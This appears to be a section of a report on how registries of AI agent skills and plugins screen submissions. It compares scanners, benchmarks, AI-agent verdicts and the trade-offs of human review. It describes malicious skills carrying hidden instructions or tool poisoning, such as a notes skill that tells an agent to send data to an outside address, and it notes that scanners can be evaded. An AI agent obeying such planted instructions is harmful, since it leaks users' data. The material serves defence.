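Suppose the author of the meeting-notes skill uploads a new version. Three scanners examine it, and each looks for different signs of trouble.

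| Scanner | What it examines | What it looks for | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Text and code, without running them | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords, installs from untrusted sources | Whether the skill has a good reason for them |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses | Known malware and bad reputations | Whether a skill has too much access or hides what it does |
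| SkillSpector | Instructions and the access the skill declares | Hidden instructions, excessive access, behaviour that doesn't match the description | What the skill does when it runs |

VirusTotal collects results from about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, and at ClawHub it also used a language model to summarise what each skill's code did. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model. If the new fifth line told the agent to send the notes to an outside address, VirusTotal might recognise the address, but probably only if someone had already reported it. SkillSpector would be more likely to detect that a skill for summarising notes has no need to send them anywhere.

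An AI agent then reads all three reports, along with the skill's origin, metadata and any past moderation. OpenClaw calls this step ClawScan and runs it on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent mainly checks whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. It writes a short public summary, called a Skill Card, and gives one of three verdicts: clean, suspicious or malicious.

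Users can install a clean skill without a warning. A suspicious skill stays available, but its page carries a warning. ClawHub blocks downloads of a malicious skill. OpenClaw explains that the author can then download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. Authors who disagree with a verdict can request a rescan and may be able to appeal. SkillSpector's findings appear as advice to users and can't block a skill by themselves.

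ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) records a typical "suspicious" verdict from February. A skill presented as a security scanner included instructions to run a program that wasn't in the folder. The agent reported medium confidence and advised users to find out where the program came from before running it. The skill's developer may have forgotten to upload it, so a warning seems more appropriate than a block.

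ClawHub now labels skills Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and gives each a separate risk level based on how much power it has. It has also added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The latest version of OpenClaw's page no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the public audit. Until Tencent fixes a gap in A.I.G, ClawHub rejects any skill containing a type of file that A.I.G can't inspect. This is a sensible default for a gate, though it will inconvenience some honest authors.

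### How far the scanners agree

In the May 2026 dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills from Koc and colleagues, SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 468.

Jaccard agreement measures how far two scanners flag the same skills:

Jaccard agreement = skills that both scanners flagged / skills that at least one of them flagged

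Agreement between two scanners is the number of skills both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. It is 1 if they flag exactly the same skills and 0 if they have none in common. Static analysis and SkillSpector together flagged 33,779 skills and had 3,511 of them in common, for an agreement of 0.104. No other pair of scanners had a higher score.

Two scanners' totals also determine the highest agreement they could have reached and how many skills both would have flagged if they had worked independently.

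| Pair | Both flagged | Expected by chance | Jaccard agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.065 | 0.849 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.094 | 0.159 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.104 | 0.135 |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that a registry shouldn't rely on any one of them. That seems right, but the Jaccard figures overstate how much SkillSpector disagrees with the others. SkillSpector flagged so many skills that its Jaccard score with static analysis couldn't have exceeded 0.135. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but this is only weak confirmation because it flagged nearly half of all skills.

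VirusTotal and static analysis disagree much more clearly. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so their agreement could have reached 0.849, but it was only 0.065. A registry that dropped either scanner would lose most of the flags that scanner raised.

The scanners also differ in which verdicts their flags go with. This table shows how many skills each scanner flagged within each verdict.

| Flagged by | Clean verdict (41,743 skills) | Suspicious verdict (25,504 skills) | Malicious verdict (206 skills) |
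|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 1,847 (4.4%) | 3,228 (12.7%) | 150 (72.8%) |
| Static analysis | 1,355 (3.2%) | 3,053 (12.0%) | 26 (12.6%) |
| SkillSpector | 13,633 (32.7%) | 19,209 (75.3%) | 14 (6.8%) |
| None of the three | 26,470 (63.4%) | 5,333 (20.9%) | 50 (24.3%) |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Koc and colleagues say this is because malware is usually in bundled files, which antivirus engines are better at recognising. Missing results may also contribute, because the dataset counts a failed or missing scan as no flag. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which may include some of the malicious ones.

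The agent judged fifty skills malicious although no scanner had flagged them. It based those verdicts on the skills' origin, metadata and moderation history. A review of the files alone would have missed this evidence.

SkillSpector's reports of tool poisoning separate suspicious skills from clean ones better than its reports of possible data theft. It reported tool poisoning in 13.6% of suspicious skills and 3.9% of clean ones. The rates for possible data theft were much closer, at 3.9% and 2.9%, and many legitimate skills have to send data somewhere, such as an email summariser that delivers its summaries.

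### How often a flag is right

Suppose every malicious verdict is correct and every other skill is harmless. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, of which 150 had a malicious verdict, so its precision is:

150 / 5,225 = 2.9%

Static analysis flagged 4,434 skills, of which 26 (0.6%) had a malicious verdict. SkillSpector flagged 32,856, of which 14 (0.04%) had one. The rate across all skills was 0.3%, so a skill that SkillSpector flagged was less likely than average to have a malicious verdict.

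These figures are low partly because they count only malicious skills as correct flags. If suspicious verdicts count too, precision rises to 65% for VirusTotal, 69% for static analysis and 59% for SkillSpector. A flag can therefore justify a second look at a skill even when it is a poor reason to block it. This applies especially to SkillSpector, whose findings often mean only that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong.

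These percentages are not measured error rates, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, with the scanners' reports as input. If the model tended to follow VirusTotal's reports, VirusTotal would appear to be right more often than it was. If the model wrongly cleared a malicious skill, any scanner that had flagged it would appear to have raised a false alarm, and a malicious skill that the scanners and the model all missed would count as clean.

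Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and call their labels a silver standard. They suggest having people label a sample of the disputed skills, but haven't committed to doing it. The model labelled 87.1% of its verdicts high-confidence, but this is weak evidence of accuracy until someone compares the verdicts with independent judgements.

### Tests on skills with known labels

Measuring a scanner's error rate requires skills already known, independently of the scanner, to be malicious or harmless. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Real attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214, which the team included only after confirming their harmful behaviour by running them in a sandbox (an isolated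 environment). Two researchers checked 300 of these and agreed with every label.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection to compare the team's own scanner, also called SKILLLITE, with several others. The table shows selected results from both teams. The last column shows what each scanner's precision would be if 0.95% of skills were malicious, the rate Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub in April.

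| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision at 0.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% | 4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 36.6% | 2% |
| Cisco, rules only | Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 9.6% | 3% |
| A.I.G | Guo and colleagues | 86.6% | 15.5% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% | 67% |
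| A.I.G | Ou and colleagues | 91.1% | 23.0% | 4% |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | Ou and colleagues | 63.8% | 27.2% | 2% |
| SkillWard | Ou and colleagues | 60.7% | 0.8% | 42% |
| SKILLLITE | Ou and colleagues | 86.9% | 5.1% | 14% |

No scanner in the table combines a high detection rate with high precision. Sentry missed only 64 of the 3,944 malicious skills, but at a real registry about 24 of every 25 skills it flagged would be harmless. VirusTotal hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly four-fifths of the malicious skills.

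Requiring several tools to agree doesn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if three different tools flagged it, the best combinations wrongly flagged just 1.2% to 1.6% of harmless skills but caught only about 36% of malicious ones. Counting a skill as malicious if any tool flagged it caught more malicious skills but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

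Scanners found harmful code more easily than harmful instructions. A.I.G caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those whose harm was entirely in the text. For Cisco's scanner with a language model, the rates were 96.5% and 83.1%. Sentry did nearly as well on text as on code, catching 97.6% of the text-only skills. This suggests that a language model can detect much of what a virus scanner can't, though the registry would have to tolerate the false alarms.

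### Why the results vary so much

VirusTotal flagged 21.6% of the whole MalSkillBench collection but 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attacks. Most of those skills delivered malware in a similar way, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only three of the 33 real skills that mainly stole passwords and other credentials.

For a registry facing that campaign, 87.9% is the more relevant figure. But it may overstate how well VirusTotal would have done on the day the skills first appeared, since antivirus companies had time to learn about them before the test. It is also weak evidence of how well VirusTotal would detect a new kind of attack.

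VirusTotal's false-positive rate of 0.1% probably also overstates its accuracy. The 4,000 harmless skills in the test were among ClawHub's most downloaded and had already passed its screening, so the test excluded any popular skill that ClawHub had blocked because of VirusTotal. In the larger ClawHub dataset, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that had a clean verdict, though some of the flagged skills may have been malicious.

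Results for the same scanner can vary widely between samples. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's scanner with its default settings on 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. It caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. The rules-only version had caught 35.6% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' test. The two tests used different skills, and Truong-Le and colleagues chose their own threshold for how many alerts counted as a detection.

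The choice of language model matters too, because adding one to a rule-based scanner can make its results worse. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small model to Cisco's scanner, detection fell to 85% and false alarms rose to 40.

Ou and colleagues also tested scanners on the 157 malicious skills from the January 2026 survey and 299 harmless ones. SKILLLITE caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. A.I.G caught 87.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 16.7% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector flagged 20.9% of the malicious skills and 20.7% of the harmless ones, so in this test it barely distinguished between them.

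That result is a poor guide to how SkillSpector performs at ClawHub, because the researchers ran it on GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model. They also designed SKILLLITE, and they ran it and most of the competing scanners on another small model. The comparison may therefore favour their design over scanners meant for stronger models. The registry would have to repeat the test with the models it planned to use.

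A detector can also learn features specific to one collection instead of general signs of malice. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and trained simple text classifiers on them. On skills from sources left out of training, the best classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Some labels were also unreliable, since 34 skills were labeled malicious in one source and harmless in another.

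Researchers have also gotten harmful skills past scanners in published tests, so a registry shouldn't expect these detection rates to hold against a determined attacker.

### What seems to reduce false alarms

Comparing a skill's behaviour with its purpose seems to help screening a great deal. SKILLLITE first uses rules to find potentially dangerous behaviour, such as reading passwords or contacting a server. A small language model then infers the skill's purpose and the access it should need, and checks whether the behaviour makes sense for that purpose. A program that deploys websites has good reason to use the network, for example, but one that reformats a document may not.

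When Ou and colleagues removed the step that works out a skill's purpose, the share of malicious skills that SKILLLITE detected in another collection fell from 96.1% to 29.2%, though it almost never raised a false alarm. Human reviewers ask much the same question about purpose, so this part of their judgement may be easier to automate than it seems.

Running the skill can also help. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent try each skill in a sandbox that blocked dangerous actions and recorded what the skill requested. A language model then considered this record, the skill's text and the results of static analysis. The complete system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 harmless ones. The same model given only the text scored 0.70 out of 1 for detection and precision combined, compared with 0.89 for the complete system.

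Five false alarms among 60 skills is a rate of 8%, but with so few skills the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 18%. A sandbox run may also miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and a second run could produce different evidence. Koc and colleagues consider this kind of testing the most accurate way to assess a skill, but too expensive to do easily for a whole registry.

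For updates, a scanner can compare the new version with the old one. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested this on 100 malicious and 100 harmless updates. At its strictest setting, their system caught all the malicious updates but also flagged 37 harmless ones. A looser setting reduced the false alarms to five and still caught every malicious update. They chose that setting using the same updates they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones.

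The same paper reports a smaller test on new skills. Fixed rules and a language model together did better than either alone, but they rejected two of ten harmless skills. Some of the paper's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of skills, so the exact results deserve little weight.

### Obsidian's move to automated review

Obsidian is the clearest example of a registry replacing most of its human review with software. It made the change in May 2026. Its staff had been falling behind even though they read only first submissions, and kepano expected coding agents to keep making the queue longer.

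The new system processed more than 2,300 queued submissions in a few days. One person spending 15 minutes reading each would have needed about 575 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. Authors now usually get a result within minutes, and a plugin that passes appears in the app within 24 hours. Obsidian also ran the system on all 4,000-plus plugins and themes already in the directory.

Obsidian's automated system checks each version of a plugin against Obsidian's rules, looks for malware and known vulnerabilities, and assesses code quality. A new plugin has to pass before it's listed, but if an update fails, Obsidian removes the plugin from search within 24 hours. Removal protects people who haven't installed the plugin yet, but existing users could receive the update before Obsidian acts. WordPress.org's cooldown is safer for existing users because it holds each release while software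 examines it.

Staff now spend their review time on popular, featured and flagged plugins. This makes more sense than reading every first submission, because a fault in a popular plugin affects more people, but a new plugin with few users may never get a human review.

Little is known about how many mistakes the system makes. Kepano warns that its public scorecards can contain false positives and false negatives, and asks users to report them, but gives no rates. Some older plugins failed the new checks, though Obsidian let them stay temporarily. Staff may have missed problems in the first review, or the rules may have become stricter or the plugins may have changed since then. The system cleared 2,300 submissions quickly, but its speed doesn't show how many harmful plugins it stopped.

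### Speed, cost and consistency

Software screens skills much faster than people can. In Ou and colleagues' tests on MalSkillBench, rules-only scanners took less than half a second per skill, SKILLLITE took 27 seconds and A.I.G took 97 seconds. Labelling skills by hand for one of the early surveys took researchers 15 to 30 minutes per skill. A registry running three copies of A.I.G, the slowest of these scanners, could examine 2,000 versions a day. People would need 500 hours to review that many at 15 minutes each.

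Full pipelines take longer than single scanners, and they sometimes fail. ClawHub allows up to 15 minutes for one complete scan in its diagnostic tests. Its public labels include Pending for audits that haven't finished and Error for those that couldn't be completed. In the May dataset, VirusTotal had no usable result for 2.7% of skills. A registry needs a rule for these cases, because publishing unscanned skills would let them bypass the gate, and holding them all back would delay honest authors whenever a scanner broke down.

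Automated scans are also much cheaper than human review. OpenClaw says it uses millions of tokens a day to scan thousands of new versions, but it doesn't give a price. If a full scan cost $1 (an invented figure), scanning 14,000 versions a week would cost about $730,000 a year, compared with $32 million for standard human review. At $10 a scan, the total would still be only about $7.3 million.

That comparison leaves out the time needed to handle flagged skills. ClawScan flagged 25,504 skills as suspicious, and spending 15 minutes reading each one would take about 6,400 hours. ClawHub avoids most of this work by keeping suspicious skills available with a warning and leaving the decision to users. But users who see warnings on more than a third of skills may well start ignoring the warnings.

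Software can also rescan skills regularly, which a volunteer team can't do, because reading 65,000 skills even once would take more than 16,000 hours. When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal, it promised to recheck every active skill daily, so that new information about malware could expose a skill that had passed earlier.

People get tired and may miss rare targets more often than common ones, while a fixed rule gives the same answer however many harmless skills it checks before a malicious one. A language model is less predictable than a fixed rule. Koc and colleagues warn that a different model or configuration could move the boundary between clean and suspicious, so the same skill might get a different verdict after an upgrade. Human reviewers can be inconsistent too. In the early survey, the two researchers initially disagreed on 17% of skills.

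Consistency also has a drawback, because a scanner that misses one harmful skill will probably miss every close copy of it. Human reviewers make more varied mistakes, so an attacker who gets one skill past a volunteer can't be sure of getting the next one past another. But a registry that finds a gap in its scanner can fix it once and rescan everything, which is much faster than retraining reviewers and having them reread the whole registry.

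## Ways to divide the work between people and machines

Scanners can examine every version of every extension, but people have time for only a few, so a registry that uses both has to choose which versions people read. At a registry that receives 10,000 versions a week, reviewers who read only the riskiest 2% might catch half as many malicious versions as reviewers who read all of them, in one-fiftieth of the time.

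### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic scans every plugin version, and a reviewer reads those with certain findings. Some plugins get a further review for quality and safety and carry an "Anthropic Verified" badge, according to Anthropic's plugin page. If an update to a listed plugin fails the security scan, later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Authors can appeal each decision once. A missed attack hurts users, while a false alarm mainly hurts the author and may delay their next security fix.

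Anthropic lists MCP servers as connectors and sorts them into tiers. It scans each new connector automatically and, by default, lists it with a Community label. If an automated assessment finds a connector highly useful to Claude users, Anthropic may pass it to reviewers, who test each of its tools. Connectors that meet the directory's requirements get a Verified label.

Here people spend their time on the most useful extensions, not the most suspicious ones. That is reasonable because a fault in a popular extension reaches more people. The ten most popular plugins account for more than half of the installations shown on Anthropic's plugin page. But a person may never review a malicious connector with few users, and an attacker who wants only a few victims doesn't need the Verified label.

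The label also means less than users may think. Anthropic warns that verification isn't a security audit and that developers can change their tools after review. They don't have to resubmit to do so. When a plugin's files change, Anthropic scans the new version, but the developer of a listed MCP server can add or alter a tool just by updating the server. A reviewer has to approve changes to the tool names shown on the listing, but not changes to the tools themselves.

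### Rules for instructions

Anthropic also has a written policy for its directories, with rules for the text of skills and MCP servers. Authors may not include hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions. Descriptions must match exactly what the extension does. An extension may not push Claude to use other software the user didn't ask for, or interfere with its use of other tools. It also may not direct Claude to fetch behavioral instructions from an outside source.

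These rules spare reviewers some difficult judgements about intent. If a skill tells the agent to follow a guide on the author's website, for example, a reviewer can reject it without deciding whether the guide is harmless. The rule doesn't settle what to do about ordinary data that an extension has good reason to fetch.

Anthropic tells users on its plugin page that there are limits to what it can review, that community plugins may install unverified third-party software, and that users should install plugins only from developers they trust. Each listing links to the plugin's contents so that users can read them before installing. Users therefore bear the risk of whatever the scan and the reviewers miss, although few of them can judge a developer they have never heard of.

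### Moderation by report

According to Model Context Protocol, users of the official MCP Registry should assume minimal to no moderation because it is a community project with limited capacity to moderate. Anyone can flag a server by opening a public issue on the project's GitHub page, and maintainers can then remove the entry. They remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities.

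In *Security*, OpenClaw also asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in a skill listed on ClawHub to tell the skill's publisher, not ClawHub. ClawHub's moderators do handle reports of malicious listings. On both registries, code made vulnerable by a careless mistake can stay available until its author fixes it.

When a registry moderates by report, maintainers judge an extension only after someone complains, and by then it may have harmed people who installed it. For example, the fake Paperclip skills on skills.sh were harmful for three weeks before a security company noticed them.

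The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project intends agents to use downstream registries, such as marketplaces, rather than its own registry directly. It expects these downstream registries to copy its entries and add their own checks. Package registries can also scan the code they host, but a remote server may have no public package to scan, which leaves only the downstream registry to check it.

Downstream registries also have to keep up with removals. When maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its entry as deleted but leave it readable, and each downstream registry decides whether to drop it. The MCP project suggests fetching new data about once an hour. A marketplace that fetched it only once a day could keep offering malware for up to a day after the official registry removed it.

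Some organisations have built the stricter layer that the MCP project had in mind. Stacklok, for example, combines automated checks with manual review of factors such as documentation and community strength in its ToolHive registry. It sorts servers into tiers using thresholds such as the number of maintainers and GitHub stars (public endorsements from users). These thresholds save reviewers time but favour established projects over good new ones. For companies with strict security requirements, Model Context Protocol suggests private registries, where their own staff can decide what to admit.

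A downstream registry could also combine two checks that no single registry now makes together. The MCP Registry verifies who controls a server's name but doesn't scan the code. Anthropic scans connectors, and its policy requires developers to control the services they connect to, but it doesn't require proof of domain ownership for its directory. A downstream registry could scan servers and accept only names verified by the MCP Registry.

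### Limits on what comes in

Limiting submissions reduces the work before anyone starts reviewing. Community lists of MCP servers take new entries as pull requests, so GitHub's controls apply to them. In February 2026, GitHub began letting project owners turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, who already have permission to change the repository (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub added a milder control in June. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that owners can cap how many pull requests each outsider has open at once. An AI agent's pull requests count toward its user's cap, and owners can exempt contributors they trust. Since August, owners have been able to set one cap for all of an organisation's repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

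Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, told GitHub that the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub was promoting the feature and gave no figures for the time it saved. Still, a cap would clearly have helped with the contributor who opened 106 pull requests at OpenClaw in one day. A cap works less well against someone who spreads submissions across many accounts or projects, and GitHub's doesn't count drafts.

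Anthropic limits each organisation to 10 plugin submissions in any 24 hours. At that rate, the account that published 677 malicious skills on ClawHub would have needed 68 days, giving reviewers more time to notice a pattern. An attacker with several organisations could go faster.

Another kind of limit is to make authors do some work first. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires authors to verify their identity and supply at least eight test cases. Five show the plugin doing its job, and three show when it should refuse, ask for clarification or do something safe instead. Authors can publish a plugin only after OpenAI has scanned any skills for security risks and reviewed the submission.

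Test cases help a reviewer see whether a plugin works, and having to write them may put off people who submit in bulk, though coding agents can write them quickly. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because a dishonest author will choose cases the plugin passes. The identity check is probably more useful for safety, since it makes it harder for a banned author to return under a new name.

Limits on intake also turn people away before anyone has judged their work, so registry operators can't know which useful extensions they lost. GitHub acknowledges in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith the most. It also says that contributing by mailing list once took so much effort that it excluded people, and that communities grew when contributing became easier.

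Developers disagree about whether it is fair to limit who can contribute. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes one who called the February controls "anti-OSS" (anti-open-source software) and said they would "gatekeep new members". Others replied that maintainers have always had the right to refuse outside contributions. They do have that right, but if most projects used it, newcomers would have few places to start. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, expects more and more projects to close pull requests. Geerling manages over 300 projects and has seen more poor AI-written submissions, but doesn't want AI to take over code review for software that could cause harm.

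Closing a project to outsiders can also make it less safe. By the end of June, GitHub let owners restrict issues as well as pull requests to collaborators. Restricting issues would be a bad choice for the MCP Registry, because people use them to report harmful servers to its maintainers.

### Limits on what an extension can do

Reviewers have less to guarantee if an extension that gets past them can't do much damage. Little currently limits the damage a Claude Code plugin can do, so installing one means trusting the developer's whole release process, as Red Hat (2026) points out.

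Permissions granted at sign-in are a firmer limit. When a user connects Claude to a remote service, Anthropic stores an access token that carries only the permissions the user granted. If the user only let a connector read a calendar, the connector can't use that token to send email, even if a reviewer missed a harmful instruction. But Claude asks for the permissions the connector lists as required, so a careless user can still grant too much.

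Labels on individual tools depend on the developer's honesty. Anthropic and OpenAI both require developers of MCP servers to say which tools only read data and which can make destructive changes. Depending on the settings, Claude can run a read-only tool without asking each time and ask the user before running a destructive one. Anthropic also rejects any tool that combines reading and writing, because the user couldn't approve one without the other. If a developer labels a destructive tool as read-only, the user may never be asked to approve it. Reviewers can test for false labels before a server is listed, but the developer can change the tool afterwards.

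A sandbox doesn't depend on the honesty of an extension's author. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Enhances Claude Code Security with a Plugin to Detect Risky Code* reports that Claude Code's sandbox restricts both file and network access. This seems to contradict Red Hat's statement that plugins run without a sandbox. Both could be right, since a sandbox around the commands an agent runs doesn't necessarily cover the hooks that a plugin runs on its own. A sandbox could stop the meeting-notes skill from sending notes to an unknown address, but it would protect less against an extension that needs broad access to do its job.

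A registry can also refuse extensions that would be especially dangerous if they went wrong. Anthropic's policy normally excludes software that transfers money or other financial assets. This avoids some costly mistakes, but honest developers of payment tools have to distribute them elsewhere.

The last limit is approval at installation. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the organisation normally has to add a connector before members can use it. Enterprise customers also get a scan of third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them. The scan usually takes one or two minutes, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. If the scan produces a warning, users have to acknowledge the risk before continuing. A failed scan blocks the extension unless an owner or another authorised person allows that version.

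Someone who knows what an organisation needs can reasonably accept a risk on its behalf. The scan has been on by default since 2 October 2026 for Enterprise customers that hadn't chosen a setting. It doesn't cover MCP servers or extensions that an organisation already had, and some customers with special privacy arrangements don't get it. Individual users have to decide for themselves. Claude reminds them that Anthropic hasn't reviewed a Community connector in depth, but they can then connect it.

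### Reading everything, 38% or 2%

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 new or changed versions a week, 30 of them malicious, and one person spends 15 minutes on each review. Let *M* be the number of malicious versions, *s* the share of them that the scanner passes to people, and *h* the share of those that people catch. Then:

malicious versions caught = *M* × *s* × *h*

In the first design, people read everything, so *s* is 100%. They are assumed to catch 60% of the malicious versions they read. In the second, they read the 38% of versions that a scanner marks suspicious, about the share that Koc and colleagues reported for ClawHub. These include 90% of the malicious versions. In the third, they read only the riskiest 2%, which include half of the malicious versions.

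The assumption that tools catch half is reasonable but uncertain. It lies between the 36% caught by the best three-tool combinations in Guo and colleagues' tests and the 61% caught by SkillWard, both with few false alarms.

| What people read | Versions | Hours a week | Malicious versions caught, out of 30 | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 2,500 | 18 | 139 |
| The 38% marked suspicious | 3,800 | 950 | 16.2 | 59 |
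| The riskiest 2% | 200 | 50 | 9 | 5.6 |

If each volunteer works five hours a week, the three designs would need 500, 190 and 10 volunteers. Most registries could hope to find only 10. Reading the 38% instead of the 2% takes 900 more hours a week and catches about seven more malicious versions, at 125 hours each. Reading everything else takes another 1,550 hours and catches fewer than two more, at about 860 hours each.

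The design that needs the least volunteer time also lets through the most malicious versions: 21 a week, including 15 that nobody has read. When people read every version, they still miss 12 malicious ones a week.

The results change a lot with the two detection rates. This table shows how many of the 30 malicious versions people would catch.

| Share the scanner passes to people | People catch 30% of those | People catch 60% | People catch 90% |
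|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 16.2 | 24.3 |
| 100% (people read everything) | 9 | 18 | 27 |

A registry gains most by improving the weaker of its two stages, the scanner or the human review. In the 38% design, human review is weaker. A perfect scanner would help the registry catch fewer than two more malicious versions a week, while reviewers who caught 90% instead of 60% would catch about eight more. In the 2% design, the scanner is weaker. If the riskiest 2% included 90% of the malicious versions instead of half, reviewers would catch seven more a week without having to read more versions.

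Scanners can be much less accurate than assumed above. Wang and colleagues tested three scanners, with fixed settings, on skills from sources held back for testing. One, SkillFortify, flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the harmless ones. If people read only what it flagged, they would catch four or five of the 30 malicious versions, compared with nine if they read a random half of all versions. The other two scanners, Cisco's and SkillSpector, flagged at most about 1% of the harmless skills, but almost none of the malicious ones.

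*SkillGate* (2026) also found a trade-off between catching malicious files and avoiding false alarms in a test with 150 malicious skill files and 1,500 harmless ones. At its best setting, a scanner called ClawVet wrongly flagged 50% of the harmless files, while another, SkillScanner, wrongly flagged 17%. Their overall scores imply that ClawVet caught about 134 of the malicious files and SkillScanner about 71.

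A registry could check its own scanner by having people read a random sample of the versions the scanner didn't flag, but this would be slow. In the 2% design, 15 of the 9,800 versions that nobody reads are malicious. A team that read 100 of these versions a week would spend 25 hours a week and find a malicious one about every 11 weeks.

Reviewers probably also catch a different share of malicious versions under each design. Only one version in 333 is malicious when people read everything, compared with one in 13 among the riskiest 2%. People tend to miss rare targets more often, so they may catch a larger share when they read only the riskiest 2%. If they caught 40% when reading everything and 80% when reading the riskiest 2% (invented figures), both designs would catch 12 malicious versions a week, but reading everything would take 2,500 hours instead of 50. Reviewers who start from a scanner's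 report may check only the parts it flags, so a registry could ask them to read each version before seeing the report. It could also give them an hour for each version in the riskiest 2%, which would still take only 200 hours a week.

The registry must also decide what happens to a flagged version if nobody reads it. It could block the riskiest 2% automatically and have people read only the appeals. This would stop all 15 malicious versions in that group, except any that a reviewer released on appeal. It would stop up to six more than having people read the whole group, because reviewers clear some malicious versions by mistake. But it would also block 185 harmless versions a week, and if every author of a harmless version appealed, people would need about 46 hours to read them.

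WordPress.org handles risky releases in much this way, and the plugin directory for QGIS, a mapping program, is similar. According to QGIS's *Security Scanning*, a critical finding blocks a version from download and approval until the author uploads a clean one. Blocking the 38% of versions that a scanner marks suspicious wouldn't be reasonable, because the registry would block 3,773 harmless versions a week, more than a third of what honest authors send.

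Permissions and sandboxes can make up for some of what designs with less human review miss. If they prevented damage from half of the 21 malicious versions that get past the 2% design each week, between 10 and 11 dangerous ones would remain. That is slightly fewer than the 12 that get through at a registry where people read everything but there are no such protections.
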